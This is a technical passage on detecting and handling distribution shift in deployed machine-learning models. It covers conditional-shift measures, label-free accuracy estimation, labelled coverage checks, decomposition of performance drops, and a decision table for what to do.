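The findings of Jin and colleagues suggest another starting point for choosing ρ. With a chi-squared ball, the worst-case loss of coverage is √ρ times the standard deviation of the indicator for a covered case. An allowance of M_X residual standard deviations has the same form, so it corresponds to ρ = M_X². For the four covariates above, ρ is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the user would take the weighted 93.7% quantile. The random-shift model's wider range, with a factor of 2.8, gives a ρ of about 0.17 and the 97% quantile.

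This link is only a heuristic. The replications measured shifts in average effects, and a prediction set's miss rate could shift more. The link is also unreliable with few covariates. The running example has only one, and a single mean difference estimates δ poorly. If that difference happened to be near zero, the user would make almost no allowance for conditional shift.

### Conditional shift when the covariates do not overlap

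Both approaches compare the distribution of Y at the same x in the two populations. This is impossible for new cases whose covariate values don't occur in the validation population, such as women in the heart-failure example. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift can then take an arbitrary value, so error bounds based on it cannot be estimated.

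Their solution is to compare nearby cases instead of identical ones. They pair the two covariate distributions by entropic optimal transport, which looks for the pairing γ that minimises

E_γ[distance between x and x′] + κ × KL(γ ‖ P_X × Q_X),

where x comes from the old population and x′ from the new one. The first term is the average distance within pairs, as in the Wasserstein distance. The second is a penalty on pairings that are far from random, and any κ above zero makes the best pairing unique. The minimum is their measure of covariate shift. Their measure of conditional shift is the average, over the best pairing, of the Wasserstein distance between the old distribution of Y at x and the new distribution of Y at x′.

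This measure exists even if the two populations have no covariate values in common. It agrees with the usual measure if the covariate distributions are the same, κ is zero, and the outcome is an exact function of x. It also implies that the new error is at most the old error plus a multiple of each shift. The multiples depend on how quickly the model's predictions can change with x, and on how quickly the loss can change with the prediction and the outcome.

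However, the measure does not fully separate the two kinds of shift. Suppose every validation patient is 50 years old, every new patient is 60, and average blood pressure rises by 0.5 per year of age in both populations, with the same spread around the average. The relation is the same, but the outcomes of paired patients differ by 5 on average, so the conditional shift is 5. If the model has learned the right slope and the loss is the absolute error, the bound allows the error to rise by 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10, although the error does not change.

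No definition could avoid this ambiguity completely, because data from two separate age groups cannot show whether outcomes differ because of age or because of a change in the relation between age and outcome. Chen and Xia estimate both shifts from samples and test their estimators on enzyme data and two image collections. The estimator of conditional shift needs outcomes from both populations, so a user can apply it only once some of the new cases have labels.

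## Checking whether the shift has harmed the model

Changes in the covariates often barely affect a model's performance, as Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. Engineers who monitor models still often treat such changes as a sign that performance has fallen. A measure of shift is also not in units of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether performance has risen or fallen, or by how much.

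### Two hospitals with large shifts

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared shift with performance on tissue images from five hospitals. The model, PathGen-CLIP, was trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, none of them from these hospitals. It decides whether an image shows a tumour by comparing it with a short description of tumour tissue and another of normal tissue. The reference data were 33,560 images from three hospitals that used the same scanner. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner.

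Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each outside hospital and measured how far each batch was from the reference images. They divided each distance by the average distance for batches drawn from the reference images.

| Measure | First outside hospital | Second outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
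| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times the baseline | about 270 times the baseline |
| Change in the model's AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

A classifier could also easily distinguish either hospital's images from the reference images. Yet the model performed much worse at one hospital and slightly better at the other, whose images had the larger Mahalanobis distance.

The 20 batches from each hospital are repeated draws from the same images, so they are evidence from only two hospitals. The baseline reflects only random variation within the pooled reference images, not the ordinary differences between hospitals.

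### Why the link is loose

As with coverage, covariate shift changes the average loss by the covariance of the density ratio and the expected loss ℓ(x), which we can write as

change in loss = r × √χ² × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of ℓ(X) in the validation data and r is the correlation between w(X) and ℓ(X). The chi-squared divergence limits how large the change can be. The correlation can take any value from −1 to 1, and it determines whether the loss rises or falls and how close the change comes to the limit.

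In the running example, with the errors assumed earlier, the chance of a missed outcome has a standard deviation of about 7.7 percentage points across the validation cases. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is 0.53, so coverage can change by at most 4.1 points. It falls by almost that much, from 90% to 86%, because the new cases move towards higher x, where the model does worse. If the mean had moved to −0.5 instead, coverage would have risen to 93%, and if the shift had affected only a covariate unrelated to the errors, coverage would have stayed at 90%. The KL and chi-squared divergences are the same for all three shifts. The formula also doesn't account for any conditional shift.

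### Population changes and faulty pipelines

Covariates sometimes change because the software that records them has failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded covariates can look the same in both cases.

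The researchers simulated both causes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model identified. Weighting by the density ratio assumes the population has changed. Optimal transport, which pairs new cases with labelled ones and transfers the labels, assumes the same people now have different recorded values. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

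| Cause of the change | Assuming no change in F1 | Weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed would have worked better than using these methods.

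Leest and colleagues' own method reproduces the fault on data with known outcomes:

1. Use the pipeline's records to find the fault and how often it occurs, such as the share of users it failed to match.
2. Introduce the same fault into the labelled validation cases.
3. Weight those cases to match the new ones on covariates that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score its predictions against the known outcomes.

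Rerunning the test without the fault gives an estimate of how much a repair would help. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for weighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. But on loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring at the music service. In week 6, matching failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little, and a fault in how the service recorded payment types mattered more. In week 8, performance dropped sharply as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The method missed this drop, which was present even without the simulated faults. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault, which is the hardest part in practice.

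### Replacing a model

A developer who retrains a model on shifted data also needs to know whether the new version will do worse on the original population. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) bound the change in loss under covariate shift. Their score for approving a replacement combines two parts of the bound. One is the Wasserstein distance between the old and new covariates, multiplied by how sharply the loss changes with the input. The other is the average difference between the two models' outputs on the new data.

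They tested the score on 20 candidates to replace a model trained on real images, after fine-tuning each candidate on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the increase in loss on the real images. At one threshold for what counts as harm, it separated harmful from harmless replacements perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but a simple measure of the models' confidence reached 0.98. Since every candidate made the same shift from real images to sketches, the ranking probably came mostly from differences between the models. The result therefore provides little evidence that the size of a covariate shift predicts harm.

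In another experiment by Anjidani and colleagues, the MMD fell while the change in loss grew. They chose paintings to label for retraining, and one strategy tried to minimise the MMD between the two collections. As the number of labelled paintings grew from 50 to 250, the MMD fell from 0.18 to 0.10, but the change in loss on the original images grew from 3.35 to 4.48. They contrast this with a strategy based on Wasserstein distance, where the change in loss shrank from 5.82 to 5.11, though it was still larger than with the MMD strategy at both sample sizes.

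### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

The model's outputs on the new cases contain more information about performance than the covariates alone. Guan and Zhou used a confidence index equal to twice the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model did worse and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. The index moved in the right direction at both hospitals, but the size of the change was misleading, because the index changed more at the hospital where performance changed less.

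Average thresholded confidence estimates the model's accuracy on the new cases from its outputs. The user finds the confidence level t at which the share of validation cases above t equals the model's validation accuracy. The share of new cases above t is the estimated accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of validation cases, t is the level that 90% of them exceed. If 84% of the new cases exceed t, the estimated accuracy is 84%. A related method, difference of confidences, subtracts the model's average overconfidence on the validation cases from its average confidence on the new ones.

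These methods assume that confidence has the same relation to correctness in the new data as in the validation data. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) makes this more plausible by calibrating each predicted class separately, because a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, also averages several kinds of confidence score. On three image classification tasks with 197 shifts, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its F1 score estimates were off by 14.8 points, so a good estimate of accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate of other measures.

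Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in scanners and imaging protocols. They advise that it works best when the labelling rules and the patient population have not changed, a condition that many of the shifts discussed here do not meet. They recommend using a small labelled sample when the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed.

The relation between a model's confidence and its accuracy can change even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a model is 80% confident about every patient in two groups, but right about 90% of one group and 70% of the other. If the second group becomes more common, accuracy falls while confidence stays the same. Białek and colleagues correct for this with PAPE, which estimates density ratios with a classifier and uses them as weights when recalibrating the model's confidence. They prove that the error in the estimated accuracy is at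 most the calibration error remaining in the new population.

Their main test used US census data, with 959 dataset-model combinations and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUC among the methods tested. Three of the paper's four authors work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. PAPE has no guarantee under conditional shift or when new cases fall outside the range of the earlier data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) ran synthetic tests with known covariate shifts. They found that plain average confidence often beat more complex methods, and that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

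### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

Another way to estimate the error rate on the new cases is to train the same kind of network twice on the same data, with different random starting values, and use the share of cases on which the two disagree. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021 that this disagreement rate was often close to the actual error rate on fresh data from the original distribution.

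This method assumes that the share of networks that predict a class matches, on average, how often that class is correct. Suppose that 90% of networks trained this way would classify a certain kind of scan as showing a tumour. Two of them chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If 90% of such scans really show tumours, a random network is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. But if only 60% show tumours, the error rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, while disagreement is still 18%. A new scanner that causes every network to make the same errors would break the assumption.

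In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed a version for shifted data, called agreement-on-the-line. They compared many networks and found that, after a transformation, accuracy on the new data was often nearly linear in accuracy on the old data. When it was, agreement between pairs of networks tended to follow the same line, so a user can fit the line without new labels. The method requires accuracy to follow a line. Li and colleagues plan to add it to MOVAL. Białek and colleagues consider methods that compare several models promising, but note that these methods need extra training and often much more computation.

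None of these estimates would notice the reversed outcomes at the hospital described earlier, because the model's outputs there are the same as before.

### Checking with labels

A random sample of new cases with known outcomes tests the model directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If true coverage is 90%, the standard error with 200 labels is

√(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 2.1 percentage points.

A fall to 80% is nearly five standard errors and easy to see. A fall to 88% is less than one.

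Suppose the user reports a problem if the prediction sets cover 172 or fewer of the 200 outcomes. If true coverage is 90%, the user will report a problem less than 5% of the time. The check would detect a fall to 80% about 99% of the time, but a fall to 88% only about 22% of the time. Detecting a fall to 88% four times in five would take about 1,500 labels.

Coverage may be inadequate even when a check finds no problem. Even if the sets cover exactly 180 of the 200 outcomes, a 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 85% to 93%. The user can instead set a minimum acceptable coverage, such as 85%, and pass the model only if the data rule out anything lower. With 200 labels, this requires at least 179 covered outcomes, and a model with true coverage of 90% would pass about two times in three. If the sets cover between 173 and 178 outcomes, the user needs more labels.

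The sample must be random. The first outcomes to arrive are often not a random sample, because a tumour's return within months is known long before anyone can confirm that another patient has stayed healthy for five years.

### Which cases to label first

The best way to estimate overall coverage is to start by labelling a random sample of all the new cases. Labelling only the strangest cases would make the model look worse than it is. After the random sample, the most useful labels are usually for the kinds of case that are rare or absent in the validation data, since the existing labels provide little information about them.

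Suppose 20% of the new cases are unfamiliar in this way. A random sample of 200 includes about 40 of them, and the standard error of coverage in that group is about 4.7 points. If the user labels 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar cases instead, the standard error for the unfamiliar group falls to 3 points. The user then has to weight the two groups by their actual shares to estimate overall coverage, and the standard error of that estimate rises from 2.1 to about 2.5 points. This loss of precision seems acceptable if the user has to decide whether to use the model on unfamiliar cases at all.

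The model's outputs on unlabelled new cases can make the estimate of the miss rate more precise. The user can make a doubly robust estimate, which predicts misses across the new cases and then corrects the average using the random labelled sample. Because that sample comes from the new cases, the estimate also works under conditional shift. If the predictions explain 30% of the variation in misses, the standard error falls from 2.1 to about 1.8 percentage points.

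### Dividing a drop between covariate and conditional shift

Once some new cases have labels, a user can ask why performance fell. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the relation between X and Y only where the two populations overlap. They define a shared covariate distribution S, whose density is proportional to

p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

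This is large only where both p and q are large. Let ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at x in the validation and new populations. The total change in loss, E_Q[ℓ_Q] − E_P[ℓ_P], is the sum of three parts:

- **E_S[ℓ_P] − E_P[ℓ_P]** is large if the shared region contains more of the cases that were already difficult in the validation data.
- **E_S[ℓ_Q − ℓ_P]** measures conditional shift, because it compares losses at the same covariate values.
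- **E_Q[ℓ_Q] − E_S[ℓ_Q]** is large if the model does badly on new cases that are rare or absent in the validation data.

To estimate the averages over S, the user weights each validation case by w/(1 + w) and each new case by 1/(1 + w). If the two samples are the same size, the first weight is a classifier's probability that the case is new, and the second is its probability that the case is old. Neither weight can exceed 1, so this method avoids the very large ratios that ordinary weighting can produce.

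In the age-band example, suppose the miss rate at each age is also three points higher at the new hospital. The overall miss rate then rises from 10% to 15%. The shared distribution has 43% of patients under 50 and 29% in each of the other bands. The three parts are 0.7, 3.0 and 1.3 points, so the changed age mix accounts for two points (the first and third parts) and conditional shift for three. But with 200 new labels, the standard error of the conditional part is at least 2.5 points, so the user could not be sure there was any conditional shift.

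Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. They had left out education on purpose, and the decomposition correctly attributed much of the drop to conditional shift. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people up to 25, most of the drop in accuracy on the general population came from covariate values missing from the training data, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented in the training data, reweighting it and retraining raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

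In a test on satellite images, the network was trained to make its features for old and new images hard to tell apart. The loss due to covariate shift in the features shrank, but the loss due to a changed relation between features and outcome grew, so accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training. Someone who compared only the features would have seen a smaller shift and might have expected an improvement.

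If the populations barely overlap, the middle part describes only a few cases, and the third part mixes the effect of unfamiliar covariates with that of any conditional shift outside the shared region. An average can also hide a group for which the model has become much worse. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) search first for such groups and then for the variables that explain the decline in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*

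### Choosing what to do

If the check fails, a user with few labels can often repair the prediction sets without retraining the model. With 200 random labelled cases from the new population, using the 181st smallest score as the new threshold gives at least 90% coverage on average, whatever caused the shift. Checking the new threshold requires further labels. Retraining on so few cases is riskier. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which labels become noisy at random while the covariates stay the same. A user can estimate the new error rate from a small sample, but a flexible model retrained on that sample may fit the noise.

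In the table below, overlap is good if nearly all the new cases resemble some validation cases and weighting leaves a usable effective sample size. If overlap is good, a user can weight the validation scores and add an allowance for conditional shift until labels arrive, but should not treat the model as having passed before then.

| Shift detected | Overlap | Labelled check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
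| No | Good | Passed | Keep the current threshold and continue to label a small random sample. |
| No | Good | Failed | Suspect conditional shift. Check how staff define and record outcomes, look for a missing covariate, and set a new threshold from new labels. |
| No | Poor | Either | Distrust the test. Use more cases or a different representation, and test again. |
| Yes | Good | Passed | Keep using the model. Watch any group in which coverage looks low. |
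| Yes | Good | Failed | Look for pipeline faults, then divide the drop. Weight the validation scores if covariate shift explains it, and set a new threshold from new labels if conditional shift does. |
| Yes | Poor | Passed | Use the model on familiar cases. Label more unfamiliar ones before relying on it for them. |
| Yes | Poor | Failed | Stop using the model on unfamiliar cases. Check familiar cases separately, and collect labels for a new threshold or a new model. |
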